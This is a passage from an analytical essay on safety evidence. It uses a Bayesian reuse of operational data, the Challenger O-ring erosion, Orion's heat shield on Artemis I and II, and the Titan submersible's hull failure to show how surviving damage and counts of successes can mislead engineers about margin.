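*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through an example with those percentages. An assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. Before any driving, they are 80% confident for each season that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate. Like other conservative Bayesian methods, the paper's method then takes the worst case that fits these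 beliefs.

With 200 summer scenarios completed without failure and no winter record, the assessor's confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, the same increase that about 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would give. Further winter driving adds almost nothing.

A simplified example shows why confidence has a ceiling. Suppose that of 1,000 cars, 800 are safe in both seasons, 100 are unsafe in both, and 100 are safe in winter but unsafe in summer. A long enough winter without failures would rule out the 100 that are unsafe in both, raising confidence that a car is safe in summer from 80% to 800 ÷ 900, or 89%. More winter driving would not raise it further, because the other 100 unsafe cars are safe in winter.

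The ceiling depends heavily on the 90% confidence that summer is no worse, which is a judgement of similarity. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify it by the drop in hard scenarios from 14% to 9%, but leave a rule for converting that drop into a confidence level to future work. Ariane 5's designers would presumably have been highly confident that their software was no worse off than before. The meaning of "no worse" also matters. Salako and colleagues distinguish a system that fails only where its predecessor also failed, because engineers have added an independent safety monitor, from one that is probably better because its makers used better methods. The two can support substantially different claims.

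The old record must also contain enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should brake. If its log shows four errors in 50,000 decisions, an assessor needs to know how many were needless stops and how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that when a log omits such details, even an assessor who tries to make cautious assumptions about them can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

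The tank's owner could avoid some of this guesswork by recording the temperature at each filling. Suppose the log showed that 10 of the 50 fillings took place in frost. Those ten would be direct evidence about whether the tank can be used outdoors in winter, but by themselves they couldn't rule out a 26% chance of bursting at each cold filling. The other 40 would count for little, because cold makes the steel less tough.

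## Damage that was not expected but did not cause failure

Suppose a careful owner also scans the tank after the 50th filling and finds a crack 4 mm deep in a weld that the makers thought was sound. The crack would have to be about three times as deep, 12.7 mm, for an ordinary filling to burst the tank, so the owner might say that there is plenty of margin.

If the crack has been there since the tank was welded, the owner is right. The proof test could have missed a crack that size, and by the Paris law it would need about 16,000 more fillings to become critical. But if it grew from nothing in 50 fillings, something the laboratory tests left out is attacking the steel. Even if its growth did not speed up, the crack would become critical after about 110 more fillings.

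Damage that a machine survives may show how much margin is left, or it may show that the designers don't understand the machine, in which case nobody knows how bad the damage could be next time. Measuring the depth of a crack isn't enough to tell which is true, so the owner has to find out what caused it. NASA has had to make this judgement about crewed spacecraft several times, including with the Space Shuttle's booster seals and the Orion capsule's heat shield.

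### The O-rings and the "safety factor of three"

Each Shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which ground crews stacked from segments. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other and each about a quarter of an inch (7 mm) thick, sealed each joint between segments, and putty was supposed to keep the burning gas away from them. The designers did not intend the rings to burn at all. But from the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors who took apart the recovered boosters sometimes found that hot gas had eroded a ring, and in some cases had also blown past it.

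In January 1985, on shuttle flight 51-C, gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius, or a little over 1 mm. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep. A year later, officials reviewing whether Challenger could fly divided the second depth by the first and claimed a "safety factor of three".

Feynman compared the erosion to a crack in a bridge. A bridge may be designed to hold three times its expected load. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, he argued, the design has failed and there was no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. He wrote that erosion was "a clue that something was wrong".

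The officials also made the mistake of comparing two amounts of damage, the erosion depth at failure and the worst depth so far, instead of two loads. Operators can enforce a limit on load, but nothing limited erosion on the next flight to the worst depth so far.

Engineers predicted erosion with a formula that assumed a jet of hot gas struck the ring and that the depth of erosion rose with the 0.58 power of the heat. They took the 0.58 from the best fit to data on a similar material, then adjusted other numbers until the formula agreed with the erosion they had seen. According to the formula, eroding a ring three times as deep would take about 6.6 times as much heat, which looks like a large safety margin.

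Feynman saw little wrong with building such a model, but he objected to "believing the answer". Some of the data points used for the fit lay at twice the predicted erosion and others at half. A ring that eroded twice as much as predicted would lose a full radius at only twice the heat. The heat was also unpredictable, because it depended on holes that formed in the putty.

### The cold launch

Flight 51-C had also been the coldest launch so far, with the joints at about 53°F (12°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, suspected that cold had made the damage worse, because a ring has to spring outward to keep the joint sealed as the booster flexes at ignition. In bench tests they squeezed a ring between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. At 75°F the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when they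 stopped the test.

The evening before Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F. The forecast was far colder. NASA's booster managers challenged the engineers' evidence, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion and then withdrew the advice. One booster joint leaked at ignition, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

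The engineers' evidence had looked weak because one of the warmest flights, at 75°F, had damaged rings too. Looking only at flights with damage, the participants could see no clear pattern. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters were recovered and inspected, four launched below 65°F, and all four had damage in the joints between segments. Only three of the 19 warmer flights did. If temperature had made no difference, four flights picked at random would all have been among the seven damaged ones about once in 250 tries. (That overstates the case slightly, since it is easy to choose 65°F after seeing the data.)

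Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used these records to estimate the risk that NASA had taken. They fitted a curve for the chance that any one of the six main rings in these joints would suffer damage at a given temperature:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156T

where p is the chance and T the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit.

| Joint temperature | Chance of damage to each ring | Damaged rings expected, out of six |
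|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 0.2 |
| 65°F | 8% | 0.5 |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 |
| 31°F (Challenger) | 82% | 4.9 |

A damaged ring destroys a booster only if gas gets past it and then past the second ring. Dalal and colleagues estimated the chance of each step from flight and test records, and concluded that the chance of a catastrophic leak was at least 13% at 31°F. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2%.

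The 13% is a rough figure. It comes from extrapolating 22 degrees below the coldest flight, along a curve chosen for convenience, and the statisticians already knew which variable had mattered. But the direction of the effect is well supported, since it agrees with the bench tests. The damage records already showed this effect before any Shuttle had been lost. A count of successes alone would have shown 24 safe flights and no effect of temperature.

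### Normalization of deviance

The presidential commission put much of the blame on a flawed decision process in which managers didn't hear, or overrode, the engineers' warnings. But the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the records of earlier launches for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), found that engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules for years. When inspectors found damage, engineers reported it, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and managers approved the judgement. The next review then took that judgement as its starting point. Any erosion was a departure from the design in 1981, but by 1985 erosion within past experience was an expected condition of flight. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

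The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that Vaughan had substituted culture for power. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he wrote that the engineers did not see the risk as normal on the night before the launch. They objected, and managers overruled them. The testimony supports him about that evening. A senior Thiokol executive told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company changed its advice.

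Vaughan's account is better for the earlier years, when the same engineers recommended flying with eroded rings. It also helps explain why they lost the argument, because they were asking NASA to reject a kind of damage they had repeatedly accepted.

Normalization of deviance has another weakness as a guide to setting an operating limit. Engineers in every test programme find surprises, analyse them and revise what they will accept. The term describes that sequence when it ends badly, but it gives engineers no way to recognise a bad revision beforehand. Critics of NASA's decision about the Orion capsule compared it with Challenger before the outcome was known.

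### Orion's heat shield

Orion carries astronauts to the Moon and back in NASA's Artemis programme. It re-enters the atmosphere at about 25,000 miles per hour behind a heat shield 16.5 feet across, made of Avcoat, a resin filled with silica fibres and tiny glass spheres. As Avcoat heats up, the resin breaks down into gas, which carries heat away, and the surface turns to char, which wears off gradually.

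The Apollo capsules and a 2014 Orion test flight also had Avcoat heat shields, which workers made by filling the cells of a honeycomb by hand. Marín (2026) explains in *Artemisa II* that NASA then switched to 186 separately moulded blocks, which were easier to make and inspect but turned out to let less gas through.

The first Orion to return from the Moon splashed down on 11 December 2022, at the end of the uncrewed Artemis I mission. Engineers had expected its heat shield to wear evenly, but they found more than 100 places where chunks of char had broken away, some over an inch deep. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) also reported unexpected melting and erosion in the bolts that had connected the capsule to its service module.

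Like the eroded rings, the damaged shield had worked. The cabin had stayed in the mid-70s Fahrenheit, and NASA said a crew would have been safe. In March 2023 Orion's programme manager, Howard Hu, told reporters that a significant amount of margin remained. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield specialist, replied that nobody could claim margin without understanding how the shield had failed. A larger loss of material, or one in a worse place, might have breached the capsule.

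### What the ground tests had missed

NASA announced the cause of the char loss in December 2024. Artemis I had used a "skip" entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises out of it and then reenters for its final descent. Between the dips, the surface heated more slowly, so less new char formed, but heat already inside the Avcoat kept producing gas. Gas can normally escape through char, but most of the Avcoat beneath it was nearly impermeable, so pressure built up until the material cracked and shed pieces of char.

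Before the flight, engineers had simulated the skip in arc jets, test facilities that blast a sample with gas heated by an electric arc. They used much higher heating rates than the capsule later met, and the extra heat quickly formed permeable char that let gas escape from the material. A test harsher than service is a safe substitute only if it makes the relevant failure mode more likely, and this one made it less likely. Amit Kshatriya, then the NASA official in charge of its Moon to Mars programme, told reporters that many small links in an "error chain" had left the agency unable to predict the loss from ground tests, The Space Review reported.

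The investigators cut about 200 samples from the shield and ran 121 tests in eight campaigns. The Avcoat cracked when they tested it in an arc jet upgraded to reproduce the milder heating of the real flight. A few patches of the shield, which engineers had identified as permeable before launch, had not cracked or lost char. Engineers also heated a block that was permeable in one half and impermeable in the other to check whether permeability explained the difference. An independent team under Paul Hill, a former Shuttle flight director, reviewed the work for three months and agreed on the cause.

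NASA had already attached the heat shield for the next mission, Artemis II, which would carry four people. Krishna (2026), in *Artemis II's last test*, reports that this shield was even less permeable than the first, because NASA had wanted the bond between the blocks and the capsule to be easier to test. Replacing the shield would have delayed the mission further. NASA kept it and changed the reentry path instead. The capsule would enter more steeply and rise less between its two dips into the atmosphere, which cut its time at high temperature from 20 minutes to 13.

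According to Hill's *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026), the new path reduced the distance the capsule could fly after entering the atmosphere from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775. Mission planners would therefore have fewer places to land if the weather turned bad.

### The engineers who objected

Camarda flew on the first Shuttle mission after the loss of Columbia. In January 2026, NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited him to a meeting on the heat shield, where Camarda says he learned that the decision was already final. He set out his objections in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026).

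His main technical complaint was that NASA could not calculate when pieces would break off. Its crack-prediction tool relied on tests of flat samples four to six inches wide. It estimated whether a crack might start, but did not model how cracks grow or how a curved shield 16.5 feet across behaves under heat, air pressure and vibration together. Avcoat's permeability can vary more than a thousandfold within one block, which makes the gas pressure very hard to compute. He also thought moisture absorbed on the launch pad might crack the blocks before flight.

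Camarda also disputed NASA's account of the skip. A chart in a NASA engineering report showed that 40 to 45% of the medium and large chunks had come off during the first dip, before the capsule rose again. He concluded that changing the path "would do little to prevent spallation", the breaking off of chunks. He also said that samples had cracked and shed material in an arc jet as early as 2019, and that engineers had dismissed the result. When he raised this at the meeting, Kshatriya answered that hindsight is 20/20.

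Other specialists shared some of these doubts. According to Camarda, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center filed a dissent against abandoning the honeycomb after the 2014 flight. Dan Rasky, a NASA heat-shield expert, criticised the decision on television after he retired. Ed Pope, a materials engineer quoted by Scientific American, said that making a proven material in a slightly different way had made new risks possible.

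Danny Olivas, another former astronaut who reviewed the evidence, agreed with Camarda that NASA lacked a complete physical picture, but came to support the flight. An analysis persuaded him that if a whole block came off, the carbon-fibre structure behind the shield would survive and the crew would get home. NASA had also let him see whatever he wanted and order independent tests. Camarda was unimpressed by the torch test of that structure, which he called a last-minute "Hail Mary".

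### The flight of April 2026

On 9 April 2026, Krishna quoted Hu's prediction that there might be some loss of char, "but not to the magnitude we saw in Artemis I". The capsule splashed down off San Diego the next day. According to *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire* (Wall, 2026), the commander, Reid Wiseman, noticed a little missing char on the shield's shoulder, where it curves up to meet the sides, but thought the bottom looked wonderful.

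After the first inspections, NASA (2026) said the char losses were fewer and smaller than on Artemis I and consistent with the arc-jet tests. NASA published a fuller analysis on 15 October. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports nine places where char had broken off, compared with 103 on Artemis I. Cracking and char loss were both about a tenth of their Artemis I levels. NASA had also changed the separation bolts slightly and put more insulation in the gaps around them, and Marín notes that the earlier erosion there did not recur.

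In August, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center began cutting samples from the Artemis II shield and X-raying its interior. They are also comparing laser scans from before and after the flight to see how much material wore away. *X-Rays and AI Reveal How Spacecraft Heat Shields Burn in Real Time* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes how researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used X-rays to watch heat-shield material break down as it happens, when previously they had only pictures from before and after. Such images could help address Camarda's complaint that NASA's models leave out how the cracks grow.

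### The two decisions compared

NASA officials cited the safe return of the previous vehicle in both cases. They had much better reasons for flying Orion, which were available before the flight.

Orion investigators made Avcoat crack on the ground by imitating the flight, and they learned from the permeable patches that permeability prevented the cracking. By contrast, the O-ring erosion formula was fitted to data from a similar material, and according to Feynman, nobody understood why some joints eroded on some flights and others didn't. The best experiment on the erosion mechanism was Thiokol's test of cold rubber, and it supported the engineers who wanted to delay the launch.

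Hu also made a prediction that the flight could have proved wrong. If the shield had come back with 80 or 100 cavities, NASA's explanation or its remedy would have been in doubt. But Hu gave no number, so a wide range of results would have fit the prediction. The O-ring formula was a weaker test of understanding because its makers had fitted it to past erosion. When the claim is only that damage will stay within past experience, a flight with worse damage becomes part of that experience, as happened when reviewers accepted the damage from 51-C.

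The most important difference is the direction of the extrapolation. Challenger launched 22 degrees colder than any earlier shuttle flight, and its seals worked worst in the cold. Artemis II spent less time in the conditions that had cracked the Artemis I heat shield. But its path was untried and its less permeable shield was more prone to cracking, so NASA still had to rely on its explanation of the cracking to judge that the better path would outweigh the worse material. NASA would not have needed such a judgement for Challenger if it had waited for a day at 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight.

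Both vehicles had a second barrier. NASA had acknowledged in 1982 that the second O-ring might not seal once the joint flexed, and cold stiffened both rings. The structure behind Orion's shield was made of a different material and had no gas trapped in it, so the cause of the char loss would not have disabled it too. But it would have protected the vehicle only if the analysis of a missing block was right, and no flight has tested that analysis.

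### What one good flight adds

The safe landing of Artemis II by itself proves almost nothing about how likely the heat shield is to fail. Artemis I also returned safely, but two safe returns can't rule out even a 78% chance of failure at the usual 95% confidence. The condition of the shield after the flight is much better evidence, because the rival explanations predicted different amounts of damage.

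Suppose that before the flight an assessor was 70% sure that NASA had understood the cause. The assessor thought that a tenfold drop in damage had an 80% chance of happening if NASA was right and a 10% chance if it was wrong. After seeing the drop, the assessor should be

(0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 95%

sure. Now suppose the assessor learned only that the crew had landed safely, and had expected this with 99% probability if NASA was right and 95% if it was wrong. Confidence would rise from 70% to about 71%.

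The result counts against Camarda's forecast that the new path would do little. If the new path had prevented only the losses after the first dip, roughly 40 of the 103 cavities should have reappeared, assuming that small pieces broke off at the same times as large ones, but there were only nine. But the new path also changed the first dip, so he may have been right about when the chunks came off. The flight also doesn't refute his point that NASA can't calculate where a piece will break away or how big it will be.

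Chance might also explain part of the improvement. On the Shuttle, 16 of the 23 inspected flights had no damage to the joints between segments, so the next flight after almost any attempted fix would probably have shown none. A drop from 103 cavities to nine is harder to explain by chance, but nobody knows how much the damage would vary between two Orions flying the same path, because each path has been flown only once.

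That shield design won't fly again. From Artemis III, NASA plans to use more permeable and more uniform blocks, which Hill expects will make the longer entry possible again without losing char. The permeable patches on Artemis I are good evidence for the change, but they covered only part of the shield. Artemis III will stay in Earth orbit, so it will return more slowly than a capsule coming from the Moon. The Artemis IV crew would then be the first to return from the Moon behind a shield made entirely of the new material.

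## The Titan submersible, 2016 to 2023

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded at a depth of about 3,363 metres, killing all five people aboard. The same hull had already withstood greater pressure 18 times, on 13 dives to the wreck of the Titanic at about 3,840 metres, one dive to 3,500 metres, and four tests in a chamber on land at pressures equivalent to 3,850 metres or more. The hull must therefore have weakened. In the chamber it had withstood the pressure found at 4,200 metres, so it must have lost about a fifth of its strength or more.

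OceanGate, a small American company, built Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. Other submersibles that go as deep typically carry two or three people in a sphere of steel or titanium. Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, wanted to carry five in a craft light enough to launch from many kinds of ship. The company made the hull from a cylinder of carbon fibre and resin, about 2.5 metres long with a wall 12.7 centimetres thick, and closed each end with a titanium ring and dome. It made two of these hulls, and after the first cracked in 2019, the second made all the dives to the Titanic.

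### Calculated depths and crushed models

OceanGate originally wanted a hull that could dive to 6,000 metres 10,000 times with a safety factor of 2.25. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Submersible implosion and loss of life* (2026), the company was willing to accept 1,000 dives to 3,000 metres with a safety factor of 1.5.

Engineers predicted that the first hull would implode at about 13,200 metres, 3.4 times the depth of the wreck, and the second at about 7,500 metres, nearly twice the wreck's depth. They applied knockdown factors to allow for buckling, but as the NTSB points out, their models still assumed a perfectly shaped wall with perfectly aligned fibres. Real carbon-fibre cylinders performed much worse than such models predicted.

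| Test article | How its makers built the cylinder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-third-scale model, 2016 | Wound fibre through liquid resin | Imploded at about 4,200 m |
| First full-size hull, 2018–2019 | Same method | Reached 4,000 m, then cracked |
| Two one-third-scale models, 2020 | Wound fibre that came with resin already in it, and cured it once | Failed, or were about to, at 2,500–3,300 m |
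| Second full-size hull, 2021–2023 | Used the same kind of fibre in five layers, cured in turn, with glue between them | Held 4,200 m in a chamber, later imploded at 3,363 m |

The investigators disagree about the test results of the 2020 models. The NTSB reports that one imploded at 2,800 metres and that OceanGate stopped testing the other at 2,500 metres because it was clearly about to fail. The Canadian investigators give failure depths of 3,000 and 3,300 metres. On either account, a full-size hull of the same strength would have imploded before it reached the wreck.

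Even the 2016 result is worrying after allowing for size. With a Weibull modulus of 20, if a one-third-scale model fails at 4,200 metres, a full-size hull should fail at about 3,570. But the first hull reached 4,000 metres on an uncrewed dive. The model may have been unusually weak, since Rush said its cylinder had a delamination, a separation between layers of the wall.

A contractor who analysed the second hull told OceanGate to measure the real strength and stiffness of its carbon fibre, because the calculations used theoretical values. The Canadian investigators found no sign that anyone did. After the accident, their laboratory cut 18 samples from a piece the builders had trimmed off the end of the cylinder. These gave a safety factor of 3.05 along the cylinder's length but only 1.11 around its circumference, below the 1.25 that OceanGate had by then adopted as its requirement.

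If the laboratory calculated that factor for the depth of the wreck, the hull should have failed at about 4,260 metres, not 7,500. The samples came from one end of the cylinder, so the rest may have been stronger or weaker. But OceanGate could have made the same measurement before anyone dived, using material it had already cut off.

### A proof test 9% above the working load

Early in 2021 OceanGate took the second hull to a pressure chamber in Annapolis, Maryland. Testers loaded it to the pressure at 4,000 metres, then 4,200, then twice to 3,850, holding it there for more than four hours each time. They went no deeper than 4,200 metres because an analysis had predicted that the titanium forward dome would yield around the window. The 4,200-metre test was only 9% deeper than the wreck. An international standard for submersible hulls calls for a test at 1.25 times the working pressure, or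 about 4,800 metres for a dive to the wreck.

The test was still the best evidence OceanGate ever had, because it loaded the hull that people would dive in. Strain rose in proportion to pressure, and the hull made less noise than the company had expected. The result suggests that the new way of building the wall had fixed much of the weakness in the 2020 models. It was good evidence that, as of March 2021, the hull could reach the wreck.

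Titan's proof test was poor evidence of how many dives the hull could survive, and the small margin was only part of the reason. If the makers of the example tank had tested it to just 9% above its working stress and knew the steel's toughness exactly, the crack calculation would still guarantee about 1,900 fillings, because laboratories have measured how cracks grow in such steel. Nobody had measured how damage grows in a wall like Titan's, so engineers could not convert its proof test into a number of dives.

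The chamber tests may also have damaged the hull. If it would have failed at about 4,260 metres, the deepest test came within 2% of that depth.

### No life test

A life test would have shown how many dives the second hull could survive, but OceanGate never ran one. It did have evidence from the first hull, which made 49 dives, only 13 of them deeper than 100 metres. People aboard heard cracking sounds on several dives in 2019, and an employee later noticed a hairline crack in the cylinder. The director of engineering refused to approve that summer's expedition to the Titanic and lost his job soon afterwards. When OceanGate tested the damaged hull in a pressure chamber, inspectors found more cracks, and the company scrapped it.

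If OceanGate had treated the first hull as a life test of the second and applied a life factor of 4, it would have limited the second hull to three deep dives, because the first cracked within 13. The second hull made 13 dives to the wreck, not counting its other dives. OceanGate could argue that the first hull's life didn't apply to the second because it had built the second by a better method, but then it had no evidence of how long the second would last.

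The Canadian investigators say that new hull materials are normally tested on full-scale models for hundreds or even thousands of cycles. OceanGate's actual plans would have required a much shorter test than its goal of 10,000 dives. To support 50 dives with a life factor of 4, a copy of the hull would have had to survive 200 cycles. Each chamber test took eight to ten hours, so 200 cycles at eight hours each would have taken about 67 days of continuous running. OceanGate would also have had to pay for another hull.

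When the contractor asked about modelling fatigue, OceanGate said its acoustic monitoring would detect damage as it happened, and that the first hull had demonstrated this. OceanGate therefore relied on the monitoring system in place of a life test.

The Canadian laboratory later estimated how much of the hull's fatigue life had been used by its 24 loadings in the chamber and on earlier dives. A perfect cylinder of Titan's design would have used less than 0.00001%. When the laboratory instead used the strength of the weakest sample from another trimmed end, the estimate was more than 82%, which implies a total life of at most about 29 such loadings. With the strongest sample, the hull should have survived. The estimate depended almost entirely on a strength that OceanGate had not measured.

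### A building method that nobody had tested

OceanGate blamed the 2020 failures on wrinkles in the carbon fibre. Thick walls wrinkle more easily, so the builders made the new cylinder in five layers, each about 2.5 centimetres thick. They wound a layer, cured it under heat and pressure, covered it with a film of glue and wound the next layer on top. Electroimpact, the company that wound the fibre, insisted on this method and paid the extra cost after OceanGate at first refused it.

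The engineers discussed making a scale model by the new method, but OceanGate decided against it to save money. The hull that carried passengers was therefore the only structure ever made this way. The earlier models, which had shown that the old method was bad, could not show whether the new one had faults.

The layered method still produced some wrinkles, which workers ground flat, cutting through fibres, before adding the next layer. When the NTSB examined the trimmed ends, it found tiny pores in the carbon fibre and gaps in the glue. It found long gaps in two of the four glue joints, between the first and second layers and between the third and fourth. The wreckage had come apart at the same two joints.

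Before OceanGate built either hull, it had reason to worry that the layers of carbon fibre might separate. Boeing had studied the feasibility of an early carbon-fibre design, according to the US Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation's *Implosion of the Submersible TITAN* (2025). Boeing's engineers considered the design viable but in need of much more work, and warned that the material was about a hundred times weaker between its layers than along its fibres.

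### What 13 dives proved

By the end of 2022, Titan had made 13 dives to the wreck without imploding. With 95% confidence, those dives could rule out only a chance of failure above about 21% per dive. Adding the dive to 3,500 metres and the four chamber tests lowers that figure to about 15%. A hull with a 1 in 20 chance of imploding on each dive would survive 13 dives about half the time.

An assessor could also have relied on prior confidence in the hull, but there was little basis for it. To be 90% sure that the hull would survive another 13 dives, a cautious assessor would have needed to be 67% sure beforehand that it could not fail. Every earlier carbon-fibre cylinder that OceanGate tested had imploded, cracked or come close to imploding.

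Relying on the count also means assuming that the hull did not change, but the NTSB concluded that it was probably damaged at the end of dive 80, in July 2022. If so, the earlier dives were evidence about a sounder hull, and only the next two dives to the wreck tested the damaged hull at that depth.

### OceanGate's case

OceanGate defended its approach on safety grounds in a 2019 article on its website. It argued that approval by an outside body was not enough, because inspectors visited once a year at best and could not ensure that a crew followed its procedures on each dive. The same limit applies to any machine whose safety depends on daily operation.

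OceanGate chose to monitor the hull on every dive, listening for breaking fibres. Ultrasonic inspection, which engineers often use on metal, seemed impractical to its staff because the thick wall weakened the signal. The US Navy had already built an uncrewed carbon-fibre hull with titanium ends in 1988 that could operate at 6,096 metres, and engineers had used acoustic monitoring on composite structures before.

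OceanGate had some evidence that monitoring could warn of hull failure before an implosion. In the NTSB's account of the 2020 tests, engineers used monitoring data to stop one test before the model imploded. The first full-size hull had also made cracking sounds before anyone found the crack, and the company had retired it without an implosion.

Other evidence suggested that a failure might come without warning. In a 2015 test, a carbon-fibre dome on a scale model failed at about 3,000 metres with no warning from the strain gauges. OceanGate reported this to its stakeholders, and the suspected reason was buckling. An employee, not the monitoring system, discovered the crack in the first hull. The company had seen one kind of failure with warning and another without, and it did not know which to expect from a wall made of five glued layers.

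### The alarm

The alarm relied on eight acoustic sensors glued to the inside of the hull. The system counted any sound above a set loudness as a "hit". According to the last of OceanGate's three directors of engineering, 30 hits in one dive turned the pilot's display yellow, and 50 turned it red, which meant the pilot had to abandon the dive. The Canadian investigators could not confirm the exact thresholds, though people told them that yellow came somewhere between 30 and 50.

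OceanGate had chosen those numbers using recordings from the cracked first hull and the 2020 models. Neither the first hull nor the models had glue between separately cured layers, as the new hull did. The company assumed that the new hull would sound like the old ones as it wore out. Suppose the old hulls made hundreds of hits as they approached failure, but the new one would make only 20. An alarm set at 50 would work well on the old hulls but never go off on the new one. To choose the right number, OceanGate would have had to load a hull of the new kind until it failed and record the sounds.

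The counting rules made the alarm even less useful. The count returned to zero after every dive, so damage that built up slowly over many dives would not trigger a warning. The system also ignored sounds at the surface and was off when Titan was in storage or under tow. Three of the eight sensors recorded nothing on any of the 2022 dives for which the NTSB had data. Staff could not tell a broken sensor from a quiet patch of hull, because they could not reach the sensors without taking Titan apart.

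Quiet dives were weak evidence that the hull was still strong. Because of the Kaiser effect, a hull that has already withstood the pressure at 4,200 metres may make little noise at 3,840 metres, even if it has little strength left.

A warning at depth would also have had to come early, because Titan took about two and a half hours to rise from the wreck. On the last dive, the crew sent a message that they had dropped two weights, and the hull imploded seconds later. The NTSB treats the weight drop as a routine step to slow the descent, but the Canadian investigators note that Titan was still about 500 metres above the seabed, and pilots normally began to slow down at about 200 metres. The implosion destroyed the alarm's data, so there is no record of what the display showed.

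### The bang after dive 80

On 15 July 2022, as Titan returned from the wreck at the end of dive 80, people on board and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. Sensors recorded a burst of sound at about the same time, and some strain readings jumped. OceanGate told staff and passengers that the noise came from the hull shifting in its metal frame. Rush looked at the data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens."

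Titan reached the wreck on the next two dives, and neither set off the alarm. On 23 July it made a third dive, to 2,954 metres. Anyone counting successful dives would have concluded that the bang was harmless.

Readings from some of the strain gauges changed after dive 80, but OceanGate had plotted the data in a way that hid this. It plotted strain and depth separately against time. Dives take different amounts of time to reach a given depth, so it was hard to compare one with another. The NTSB plotted strain against depth, much as engineers plot strain against stress when they test a metal. Through dive 80, the points lay on a straight line. From dive 81 onwards, the line for some gauges was curved at depths of less than about 500 metres and straight at greater depths.

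The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had separated and were moving independently near the surface, until the water pressed them together. A loose pile of paper behaves in a similar way. It gives easily at first, but is as stiff as a solid block once the sheets are pressed together. If the wall had been crushed, the line would have changed at every depth. An operator who checked only the readings from the deepest part of the dive, where the load was greatest, would have seen nothing wrong.

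The Canadian investigators measured the change at one gauge, at the top of the cylinder near the middle. They compared how fast strain rose with depth on a dive to the wreck in August 2021 and on dive 81.

| Part of the descent | August 2021, compared with that dive's overall rate | July 2022 (dive 81), compared with that dive's overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10–300 m | 21% faster | 98% faster |
| 300–600 m | 8.5% faster | 29% faster |

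Over the full descent, the rates on the two dives were almost identical. The first 300 metres are less than a tenth of the way to the wreck, so the change there barely affects the average. The 21% from 2021 also makes the change harder to interpret. It might mean that the layers had begun to separate a year before the bang, or that this gauge gave odd readings under light loads.

The data from dive 81 existed three days before Titan's next dive to the wreck and eleven months before the submersible imploded. They would have been a useful warning if someone had known what to look for. OceanGate had none of the predicted readings that Peck's method requires, and some of its gauges were not working.

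OceanGate also lacked an engineer with the authority to halt the dives. Its director of engineering in 2022 was a software specialist who, by agreement, left mechanical and materials questions to Rush and the chief operating officer. Earlier employees who objected had lost their jobs, including a director of marine operations who in 2018 reported visible gaps and delaminations in the trimmed ends of the first hull. The Marine Board lists the threat of dismissal among the direct causes of the accident, along with the company's heavy reliance on monitoring data it did not properly analyse.

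### How a separated wall collapses

The NTSB concluded that the hull probably failed by local buckling, in which part of the wall suddenly bends out of shape. It found evidence in the wreckage that layers of the hull had separated earlier. Between the first and second layers, the glue was rubbed flat and worn-off particles had collected in the gaps, so the two surfaces must have been sliding against each other before the implosion.

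Separation makes buckling much easier because a plate's resistance to bending rises with the cube of its thickness. Count each of the five layers as one unit. An intact wall then has a stiffness of 5³, or 125. If the innermost layer comes loose, the wall acts as a plate one layer thick beside another four layers thick:

1³ + 4³ = 65, about half the original stiffness

If the wall also separates between the third and fourth layers, it becomes three plates of one, two and two layers:

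1³ + 2³ + 2³ = 17, or 14%

This exaggerates the loss for a real hull, which is curved and may have separated over only part of its area. The investigators also could not tell how far the second separation had spread before the implosion. But the calculation shows how a hull can become much easier to buckle while keeping all its material and giving nearly normal strain readings at depth.

### What happened to the hull after the bang

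The hull reached the wreck twice after the bang on dive 80, so the bang does not fully explain the implosion. Strain readings barely changed between those two dives. The NTSB therefore inferred that something damaged the hull further after dive 82, but could not determine what.

Ice may have damaged the hull. OceanGate could not afford to ship Titan home after the 2022 season, so it left the submersible outdoors in St. John's, Newfoundland, until February 2023. The average low temperature there that winter was −5.5 °C. Any water that had seeped into the hull wall would have expanded as it froze and could have forced layers apart, but nobody has shown that water got in.

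Towing is another possible explanation for the damage. In earlier years a ship had carried Titan on its deck, but in 2023 a different ship towed it on a floating platform through the open Atlantic. On 24 May the platform partly sank, putting Titan's stern about two metres under water. The NTSB lists the repeated jolts from towing as a possible cause. A study for the Canadian investigators found that the stresses from towing alone were too low to have caused significant damage, even during that incident. That makes towing the less likely explanation, though it might still have spread existing separations.

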